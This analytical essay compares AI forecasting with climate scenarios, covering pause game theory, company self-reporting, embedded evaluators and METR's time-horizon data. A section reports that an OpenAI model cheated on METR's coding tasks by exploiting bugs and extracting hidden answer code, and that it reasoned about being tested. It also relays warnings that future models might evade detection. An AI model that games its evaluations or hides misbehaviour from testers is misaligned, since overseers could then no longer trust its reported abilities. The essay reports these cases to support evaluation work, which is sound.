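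A later start still might not slow progress. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei says in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will recover part of the lost time. He also says that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. If so, the transfers may slow its progress for longer than the delay does.

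Outsiders could check a future pause if the company gave an auditor its training schedule before it had any reason to change the schedule. The auditor could then compare the schedule with records of how the company used its chips. If the company had moved them to other capability research, the pause would have slowed capability progress less than its length suggests. Scores released by companies wouldn't settle this, partly because outsiders can't verify all of them.

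Embedded evaluators seem well placed to do the job, but they need to see the records. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have so far given them less than the employee-like access they promised. Even with full access, an auditor could confirm that a company stopped for six weeks but couldn't observe how far it would have got in that time.

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

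Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

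The condition on this commitment makes sense for a company that believes a less careful rival would take its place. It also means that Anthropic is not bound by the commitment in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. If every company adopted the same rule and none had a large lead, none would have to stop.

A company can instead make its promise depend on what its rivals do. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic pledged in June to slow down if every rival did too. Fudan University summarises a report that defends the same idea on the grounds that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind and achieves little for safety. The report says well-funded laboratories in several countries should stop together and let others verify that they have stopped. Tech Trenches objects that a company never has to keep such a pledge, because some rival will always refuse.

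Anthropic's six-week delay met neither condition. Amodei says no incident prompted it, and he didn't wait for OpenAI to match it. The February policy is therefore an incomplete guide to what Anthropic will do, and a scenario based on the policy as a fixed rule would have missed the delay.

### A game between two companies

Two companies choosing between slowing down and racing are in much the same position as two governments that each wonder whether the other will race. Each company must choose before it sees the other's choice. The scores below are invented, and each is for the company choosing the row.

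| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Both companies do best if both slow down. But a company that slows down alone gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance, in one company's opinion, that the other will slow down. Its expected scores are:

*slow down: 3p*

*race: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p*

Slowing down is better when *p* is above one half. It scores only 0.1 more than racing at 55 per cent and only 0.1 less at 45 per cent. But if both put *p* at 55 per cent, both slow down and get 3, whereas at 45 per cent both race and get 1.

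An aggregate model with one planner can't produce this result, because the planner has no one else's decisions to guess. The companies would reach different outcomes in the two cases even if chips, money and algorithms were the same in both. The jump resembles what happens when a government acts only if a forecast passes a set threshold.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 people at leading AI companies, describes a similar problem. It says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to help develop the tools for a joint slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Without it, two companies that both want to slow down may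 still race because each thinks the other expects a race.

### When an announcement changes anyone's mind

A company's public support for slowing down proves little by itself about whether it will slow down. In the game, a company that intends to race scores 2 if its rival slows down and only 1 if the rival also races, so it too has a reason to praise restraint. The nine hours of endorsements in September could therefore have come from sincere companies or insincere ones.

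A pause that requires a sacrifice is better evidence if it's hard to fake. Suppose a company thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that its rival will slow down, and the rival then announces a pause. The company expects a sincere rival to announce a pause 60 per cent of the time, and a rival that means to race to do so 40 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 27 would announce a pause and mean it, and 22 would announce one and race anyway. The chance that the rival is sincere rises to 27 out of 49, or 55 per cent, which is enough to make slowing down the better choice.

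If outsiders can't check pauses, a company that means to race may announce one as often as a sincere company does. The estimate then stays at 45 per cent and both companies race. But if an auditor reduces the share of racing companies that falsely announce a pause to 10 per cent, the estimate rises to 83 per cent. In this game, the auditors that the White House accord requires could slow the race more than a longer pause that nobody can verify.

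OpenAI says it stopped training in September although this hurt its competitive position and it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This doesn't fit the game as it stands, in which a company should stop only if it trusts its rival. OpenAI likely stopped because the incidents had made racing worse for the company itself. If racing with insecure systems takes one more point off a company's score, its expected score from racing falls from 1 + *p* to *p*, and slowing down is better at any level of trust above zero.

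The pauses aren't good evidence that the companies were responding to one another. OpenAI stopped twice after its own accidents, and Anthropic says it delayed pretraining on its own initiative. Showing that one pause led to another would require records of what each company believed about its rival and when it decided.

### Leaders, followers and everyone else

The same scores help to explain Anthropic's February policy. A company with a large lead loses less by slowing down alone, because its rival needs time to catch up. If *s* is the company's score when it slows down alone, slowing down is better when:

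*p > (1 − s) / (2 − s)*

With no lead, *s* is 0 and the threshold is one half. If a moderate lead raises *s* to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. If *s* is 1, the company does not need to trust its rival at all. From this point of view, a rule that ties pausing to a lead is reasonable, though it lets the company decide what counts as a significant lead.

A joint slowdown may be less attractive to the company that is behind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for everyone to slow down. If a slowdown would keep the companies in their current order, the follower might score it at 2 instead of 3. Its expected score would then be 2*p* from slowing down and 1 + *p* from racing, so it would race unless it was certain that the leader would stop.

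David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a related complaint that Amodei's proposed laws are "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and small companies can't. His and Karpf's criticisms don't depend on Amodei being insincere. A sincere proposal can still benefit the company that makes it, and rivals will take that into account.

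Some people at the leading company may also think it matters who wins. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic might put the chance of a good outcome at about 80 per cent if it moves fast and about 60 per cent if somebody else does. With those figures, stopping alone looks like a mistake. But every company can think it is the careful one, and if they all do, they will all race.

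The real race also has more than two competitors. Suppose a slowdown works only if three rivals all join, and a company thinks each is 80 per cent likely to do so, independently of the others. The chance that all three join is then 51 per cent. A law reduces this problem because it binds everyone at once, which is Amodei's argument for legislation.

All of this assumes that companies prefer a joint slowdown to racing alone. Amodei's position on that is unclear. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. If he would, better verification could bring him to accept one. Otherwise, no amount of trust would, although he might still accept a slower pace.

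### Few decision-makers in climate change too

The contrast with AI understates how much emissions depend on a few organisations. The Carbon Majors database, which traces carbon dioxide to the companies that produced the fuel or cement, attributes about half of the world's fossil emissions in 2023 to 36 companies, many of them state-owned.

That figure exaggerates each company's control, because billions of people buy the fuel. If one company closed a coal mine, another could often sell more coal to the same power stations. The figure would measure control better if all 36 companies cut production together, much as the leading AI companies would have to stop together to halt progress.

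Governments have more direct influence. China's coal use more than doubled between 2000 and 2010, and that increase made up most of the world's growth in coal use. One country changed the world trend, which is partly why RCP8.5 looked more realistic in 2011. Aggregate scenarios were still possible because no official chose the total, which came from thousands of power stations, steelworks and building projects over ten years. Scenario makers could represent it as faster growth in coal use without modelling who had approved each plant.

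IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* (2007) describes part of the strategic problem as "strategic uncertainty," one of the kinds of uncertainty that come from human choices. It arises because people can use information to their own advantage. For example, a firm that knows it could cut emissions cheaply may exaggerate the cost to get a weaker rule or a larger subsidy. The IPCC notes that researchers usually study this with game theory, assuming that one side knows more than the other.

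An AI company that hides how far ahead it is, or whether it has really paused, closely fits this description. But in the two-company game, the companies can still race even when neither has any secrets and both know all the scores, because each has to guess what the other will do.

Climate modellers mostly make assumptions about strategic behaviour. SSP2's dates for global cooperation, for example, do not come from a game-theoretic model of governments. The assumption is crude, but readers can see it and replace it without breaking the emissions model.

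AI modellers could do the same, although their assumption would affect the results differently. World emissions are the sum of every country's emissions, so if a country with 30 per cent of the total cuts its emissions by a tenth, the total falls by about 3 per cent, as long as other countries don't respond. The AI frontier is set by whichever company is most advanced. It stops advancing if every company stops, but if only the leader stops, it advances again once the second-place company overtakes the leader, and if only the third-place company stops, the frontier is unaffected.

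One AI company may have less influence on the trend than its size suggests, and a group of them may have far more. The 2026 pauses are consistent with this: OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at different times and for different reasons, and the index kept rising. An aggregate scenario can treat pauses like these as noise, but not a joint agreement or a government order, and the past trend doesn't show when either will come.

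AI development can also change course faster than emissions can. A coal-fired power station runs for decades, so a change of policy usually lowers emissions slowly. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models in September and restarted it within two weeks. A scenario with yearly figures would not show that pause, but a longer joint pause could make its next figure wrong.

### What scenario games can add

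Scenario games, such as the wargames behind *AI 2027*, are one way to study decisions that a trend can't predict. Players make choices in rounds, and an organiser describes what happens after each one. In Intelligence Rising, a separate series of games, teams compete to develop advanced AI.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on organisers' experience of 43 Intelligence Rising games over four years. It reports that races between teams tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

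An agreement might fail because one side can't inspect the other, but scenario writers wouldn't learn this from a pathway that shows only rising computing power. Players who have to keep such an agreement soon notice the problem, and the writers can then include it in their scenarios.

The games don't show how often real companies would race. The organisers decide what players lose by racing and how quickly cheating is discovered, and players don't lose a real company or election if they choose badly. People who agree to play a game about AI races may also expect a race. Even without these problems, a few dozen games would give only rough percentages. If 5 of 25 games ended in an agreement, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 7 to 41 per cent.

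Comparing two versions of the same game would be more informative. The organisers could tell half of the groups that a rival has announced a pause, and the other half that an auditor has confirmed it. If the second half slowed down much more often, that would be some evidence that verification changes decisions, even if both halves were more cautious than real executives. To reliably detect a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share of groups that slow down, the organisers would need about 100 groups for each version. Running that many day-long games would be hard, but one-hour games about a single decision would be easier.

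Anthropic's next decision would be a good subject for a role-playing exercise. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's security in January. Players could take the parts of Anthropic, OpenAI, a Chinese developer and the American government, and decide how to respond to an extension.

Scenario writers could then build separate branches for a brief pause by one company and a long one by all of them. At 14 points a year, six months without progress would leave the index 7 points below the trend. The games couldn't provide a probability for that branch, but they could show what each company would need to know about the others before it agreed to stop.

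## What oil companies and AI companies report about themselves

Players in a game about Anthropic's next decision would want to know how fast its research is going, and most of what outsiders know about that comes from Anthropic. AI companies have reasons to distort what they report about their progress. Climate scenarios had this problem too. Oil companies ran their own climate models and told the public something different from what the models showed.

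### ExxonMobil's own projections

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, scored every warming projection they could find in the company's records. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

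Ten of the 16 projections matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. Four of the others had too little warming and two had too much. But a projection can miss because the climate model is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate these causes, Supran and colleagues also calculated how strongly temperature responded to forcing in each projection:

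*implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing*

This test expresses warming per unit of forcing as degrees per doubling of carbon dioxide, which causes a forcing of 3.7 W/m². Suppose a model projected 1 °C of warming from 2 W/m² of forcing, and the world then warmed 0.5 °C from 1 W/m². The model projected twice the actual warming, but its response of 1.85 °C per doubling was exactly right. On this test, 12 of the 16 projections matched. Between 63 and 83 per cent were accurate, depending on the test and on how one counts projections that share a graph.

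A skill score compares a projection's errors with those of someone who expects no warming at all:

*skill = 1 − (typical error of the projection) / (typical error of a no-change forecast)*

If the no-change forecast is typically wrong by 0.6 °C and the projection by 0.2 °C, the skill is 67 per cent. The 16 projections averaged that score, and the company's own models averaged 72 per cent. Another 18 projections by academic and government scientists averaged 69 per cent. These scores slightly overstate everyone's skill, because the world warmed fairly steadily and any straight line with about the right slope would have scored well. ExxonMobil's average slope was 0.20 °C a decade, compared with 0.19 °C for the independent scientists.

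Company leaders gave the public a different impression. A 1988 internal memo described a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 2013 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent". Two years later he said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3 °C.

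Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, so the company didn't hide all its science. It misled people mainly through its public statements. Two of the study's three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, which is a reason to check their work. Anyone can do this, because the documents and the temperature records are public.

### Measurements the companies didn't control

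A climate researcher in 1990 could study global warming without any data from ExxonMobil. Scientists had measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and weather stations and ships recorded temperatures around the world. Supran and colleagues averaged five temperature records, which reduces the effect of an error in any one of them.

Companies can understate their methane emissions more easily. They often estimate leaks by counting equipment and applying a standard leak rate, which misses the extra gas from a broken valve. But methane absorbs light at particular wavelengths, so satellites can detect large plumes, and analysts can combine the readings with wind data to estimate how much gas is escaping. Satellites miss many small leaks and can't detect methane through cloud. Even so, a company that omits a very large leak from its emissions figures risks someone else finding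 it.

Some inputs to climate scenarios cannot be checked this way. For instance, satellites cannot measure how much it would cost a firm to cut its emissions. Climate researchers therefore faced adversarial incentives, but they could measure the most important results themselves.

AI researchers can check some of what AI companies report, since anyone with access to a released model can test it. They have no independent way to test unreleased models or to measure how much of a company's research its AI systems do.

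### How Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

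According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate the work. The models may have overrated Claude's contribution, and an employee who writes that Claude fixed something may not mention an hour of corrections. If Anthropic used the same method for both months, such errors probably don't explain the whole rise, but the true share in August could be well above or below 26 per cent.

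In the same month, Anthropic released a system card, or safety report, for its new model, Claude Opus 5.5. The company reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The index measures something different, so this finding does not necessarily contradict it.

Thomas Kwa's argument about faster coding also applies here. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time and Claude's part took people no time, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the rest of the work about one and a half times as fast.

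Claude's part of the work still takes people time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. A company study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* found that AI agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up and supervising AI also rose from 10 per cent of employees' sessions with it in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

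More output doesn't always mean faster progress either. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that engineers at Anthropic submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, though according to the study, more code isn't necessarily better code. Even more research might have only a modest effect. With GATE's default values, a fivefold increase in research would raise the growth rate of software efficiency by about 25 per cent.

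METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. This estimate is also compatible with the system card. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. On that basis, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, less than a doubling. But at the top of METR's 95 per cent interval, 2.8 times, the same calculation gives about 2.4, so a doubling is still possible.

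Employees' impressions are a poor measure of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal Slack polls, some said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026) concluded in a May review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

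### A model that cheats on its test

In June, METR had trouble measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

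METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how the evaluator treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
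|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | Beyond the reliable range |

An invented example shows why the way evaluators count cheating has such a large effect on a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. Out of ten attempts at a long task, a model succeeds honestly in four, cheats in four and fails in two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual method, 67 per cent if the evaluator leaves those attempts out and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the model's horizon under METR's usual method and within it under the other two.

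The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The usual method, which counts cheating as failure, may understate what the model can do, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success rewards a real skill, finding weaknesses in software, but not the one METR designed the tasks to test.

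METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, so it had to rely partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It still concluded from those scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research.

An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. METR also warned that much less misbehavior in future models could be a bad sign, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Measuring the weather doesn't change it, although temperature records still need corrections for other reasons, such as a city growing up around a weather station.

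### Reasons to overstate and to understate

ExxonMobil gained from public doubt about warming, so readers could at least guess which way its statements were slanted. That is harder with AI companies, because they can gain from errors in either direction.

Investors may pay more for a company whose technology seems extraordinarily powerful. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, suggested in June that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after the company had filed confidentially to go public. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

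A company may prefer to look less advanced to regulators, because reporting that it has crossed a safety threshold invites stricter rules. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, has a critical threshold for AI that improves itself. Companies also have reasons to hide their progress from rivals. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said one reason for redacting METR's November report was that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

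AI companies may understate as well as overstate, so scenario writers can't treat 26 per cent as an upper or lower limit. Writers can still compare what a company tells investors with what it tells regulators in the same month. Anthropic published both the striking index and the modest finding in its system card, which is mild evidence against simple exaggeration. None of this shows that Anthropic or OpenAI has published a false figure.

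### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the most promising remedy so far, because they can see data that outsiders can't. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-level access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design.

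METR wrote its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), under a separate arrangement that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and state its main conclusions freely, but readers can't check how it reached them. If the October terms work as described, METR's later reports should contain much more of the evidence.

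The companies didn't offer such terms at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It still reserves the right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before.

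*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the narrower agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. thezvi points out that evaluators won't have access to Slack and that no agreement covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He welcomes the work, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September.

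Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

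Money can compromise evaluators as well. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But it directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and other nonprofits avoid that conflict, but they still need a company's permission to enter.

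Illinois will require audits from 2028, which would make outside checks less dependent on a company's goodwill, but scenario writers need better data before then. In the 13 months from December 2026 to January 2028, Epoch AI's index would rise by about 15 points at its recent pace of 14 a year, or by about 31 at the rate of 29 a year that METR measured at Anthropic. Even a 15-point rise would exceed the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. An audit that covered only whether a company followed its own safety plan would also not verify the speed of its research.

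### Ranges that show where the data came from

Until outsiders can check more of the figures, scenario writers could state who can verify each one and choose its range accordingly. The scheme below is an inference from these cases.

| Who can check the figure | Example | How a scenario could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | A released model's score on a public test | As a starting value, with the usual margin of error |
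| An evaluator with private access | METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration | With the evaluator's widest range and a note on redactions |
| Only the company | Claude's 26 per cent share of research | In one version of the scenario, with another version that leaves it out |

METR's widest range for the acceleration at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times. Multiplying an earlier pace of about 15 points a year by this range gives 20 to 45 points a year, so an index at 174 in November 2026 would reach between 194 and 219 a year later. These figures are rough because Anthropic's index is not identical to Epoch's, but a single line to 203 would leave out most of METR's uncertainty.

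If a company withholds its most surprising results, even a wide range of estimates from an evaluator may be entirely too high or too low. The IPCC deals with a similar problem by stating its confidence in the evidence separately from the likelihood of an outcome, and AI scenario writers could do the same.

They could also show how much a doubtful figure matters. If Claude's true share of the work in August was 13 per cent instead of 26, speeding up that share alone could make research at most 1.15 times as fast, instead of 1.35. A scenario in which research doubles in speed would then need a better explanation for the rest of the speedup.

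## How long a scenario stays current in each field

Figures go out of date even after outsiders have checked them, and figures about AI do so faster than figures about emissions. The dates of two recent projects, the CMIP7 scenarios and *AI 2027*, give a rough idea of how much faster.

### Two timetables

The CMIP7 designers first met in Reading, England, in June 2023. The AI Futures Project started drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

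| Date | CMIP7 scenarios | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Designers hold their first meeting | |
| January 2024 | | Authors start the first draft |
| September 2024 | Modellers begin work on the emissions figures | |
| December 2024 | Designers submit their paper to a journal | Outside readers comment on a draft |
| April 2025 | | Authors publish the scenario |
| November 2025 | | Authors have moved their dates later |
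| February 2026 | | Authors put reality at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | The journal publishes the paper | Authors move their dates earlier |
| August 2026 | | Authors put reality at about 75 per cent of the pace |
| September 2026 | Organisers release the emissions data | |
| 2028–2029 | IPCC report due | |

*AI 2027* took fifteen months from first draft to publication, and the CMIP7 design paper spent sixteen months at the journal alone. More than ten of those sixteen months passed between the start of public review and the arrival of a revised version. The two fields differ more in how often the figures change after publication. Climate modellers start a new round every six or seven years, whereas the AI Futures Project published four forecast updates or gradings between 31 December 2025 and 16 August 2026.

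Climate scenarios also go out of date. In the previous round, the historical data ended in 2015 and the climate runs finished in 2020, so several of the projected years had already passed by then. Van Vuuren and colleagues add that studies of climate impacts, which depend on those runs, came even later, and that the IPCC's volume on impacts could make only limited use of them.

The CMIP7 organisers saved time by doing several steps at once. Modellers began work on the emissions figures before the designers had submitted their paper, and climate modellers made their first runs months before the public release of the data. The scenarios also match observed emissions up to 2023, and Hausfather notes that they diverge from one another only after 2026.

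### Sixteen months of growth

In the 2000s, carbon dioxide emissions grew by about 30 per cent in a decade. At that rate, they grow by 3.6 per cent in sixteen months and take about 26 years to double. AI time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon becomes a sixteen-hour one in sixteen months.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the two quantities are not equivalent. A tonne of carbon dioxide is a physical amount with roughly the same effect on the climate whichever year people emit it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases the time horizon on how long human experts take to complete a set of software tasks. A model whose horizon rises from one hour to sixteen doesn't do sixteen times as much useful work. At the recent pace, Epoch AI's index would rise about 19 points over the same sixteen months,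 which seems a much smaller change.

Revenue growth is less likely to be a product of the chosen scale. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, or roughly every thirteen months at that pace. So AI does change much faster than emissions, even if the factor of 16 overstates how much its effects grow.

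A climate scenario can also remain useful with an old starting value, because warming depends mostly on the total emitted over many years. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so if emissions drifted steadily to 3.6 per cent above the assumed level over sixteen months, the extra would be about 1 billion tonnes, compared with the 2,814 billion emitted by 2100 in the Medium scenario. If an AI scenario's starting horizon is four doublings too low, all its later milestones come sixteen months too late, which is a large error when its main events happen within three years.

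### Why the doubling is unsafe to extend

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months. The table starts from 40 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

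| Doubling time | Growth in 16 months | Growth in 4 years | Horizon after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 22-fold | 10,300-fold | 206 working years |
| 4 months | 16-fold | 4,100-fold | 82 working years |
| 7 months | 5-fold | 116-fold | 2.3 working years |

Projections from the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of about 4.5 after sixteen months and about 90 after four years. Evaluators also couldn't check the longer figures against human performance, because they can't time an expert on an 82-year task.

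The trend may also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing power. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computing power for this training can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips, but one that already uses half can only double it. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

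Software tasks with checkable answers are also a narrow sample of work. METR's update included tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the benchmark trend greatly overstates the length of real research tasks AI can do. He finds that the length of tasks in OpenAI's own work that AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. Four months of one company's data can't establish a long-term rate, but they are a good reason not to treat the table as a forecast of what AI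 will do at work.

The error could also go the other way. Lifland and colleagues say that people strongly disagree about how much the horizon's growth will speed up, and that it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best 80 per cent time horizon for AI at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with almost eight months of the year left, the best measured value reached 3.1 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach the median forecast in about 16 days and about 12 hours by the end of December.

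The experts may have expected a slowdown, or answered before they could see the new measurement. METR's estimates for the strongest models are also very uncertain, so the true figure could be quite different from 3 hours 6 minutes. But a policymaker who read the survey in the summer would have found that models had already nearly reached its year-end figure.

Individual forecasts have become outdated as quickly. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a prediction about time horizons, made in mid-January for the whole year, that its author considered clearly too conservative by early March. The author also thought a prediction about AI and top mathematics journals had failed, but found the result ambiguous after looking more closely. A measured result can exceed a forecast within weeks, while people may take months to agree on whether a less exact prediction has failed.

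### Two gradings of *AI 2027*

When *AI 2027* came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. By November 2025 they had moved to 2030 and 2035. In April 2026 they moved their dates for full coding automation earlier, Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so after seeing results from new models and adopting a shorter estimate of the doubling time. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines full coding automation as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

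Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but not every revision came from new evidence about AI. In July 2025 Lifland pushed his median forecast two years further out, partly because the team had corrected its forecasting model.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated, for each numerical prediction, how fast real progress was compared with their scenario. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

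Overall, they estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario has AI research take off at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, the take-off would begin after 32 months, in late 2027. When they allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, their estimate moved to mid-2028.

The 65 per cent is an average across categories of predictions. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, and taking their median 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing, which they think is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI than direct measures of capability. That is a fair reason, but the choice of method could change the grade by 19 points.

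In August the team put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, or about 75. By then it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow, and the late-2025 computing predictions. It had also started making separate estimates of how much public and internal models speed up research. Because of these changes, the rise from 65 to 75 is poor evidence that AI progress sped up between February and August, though it may have.

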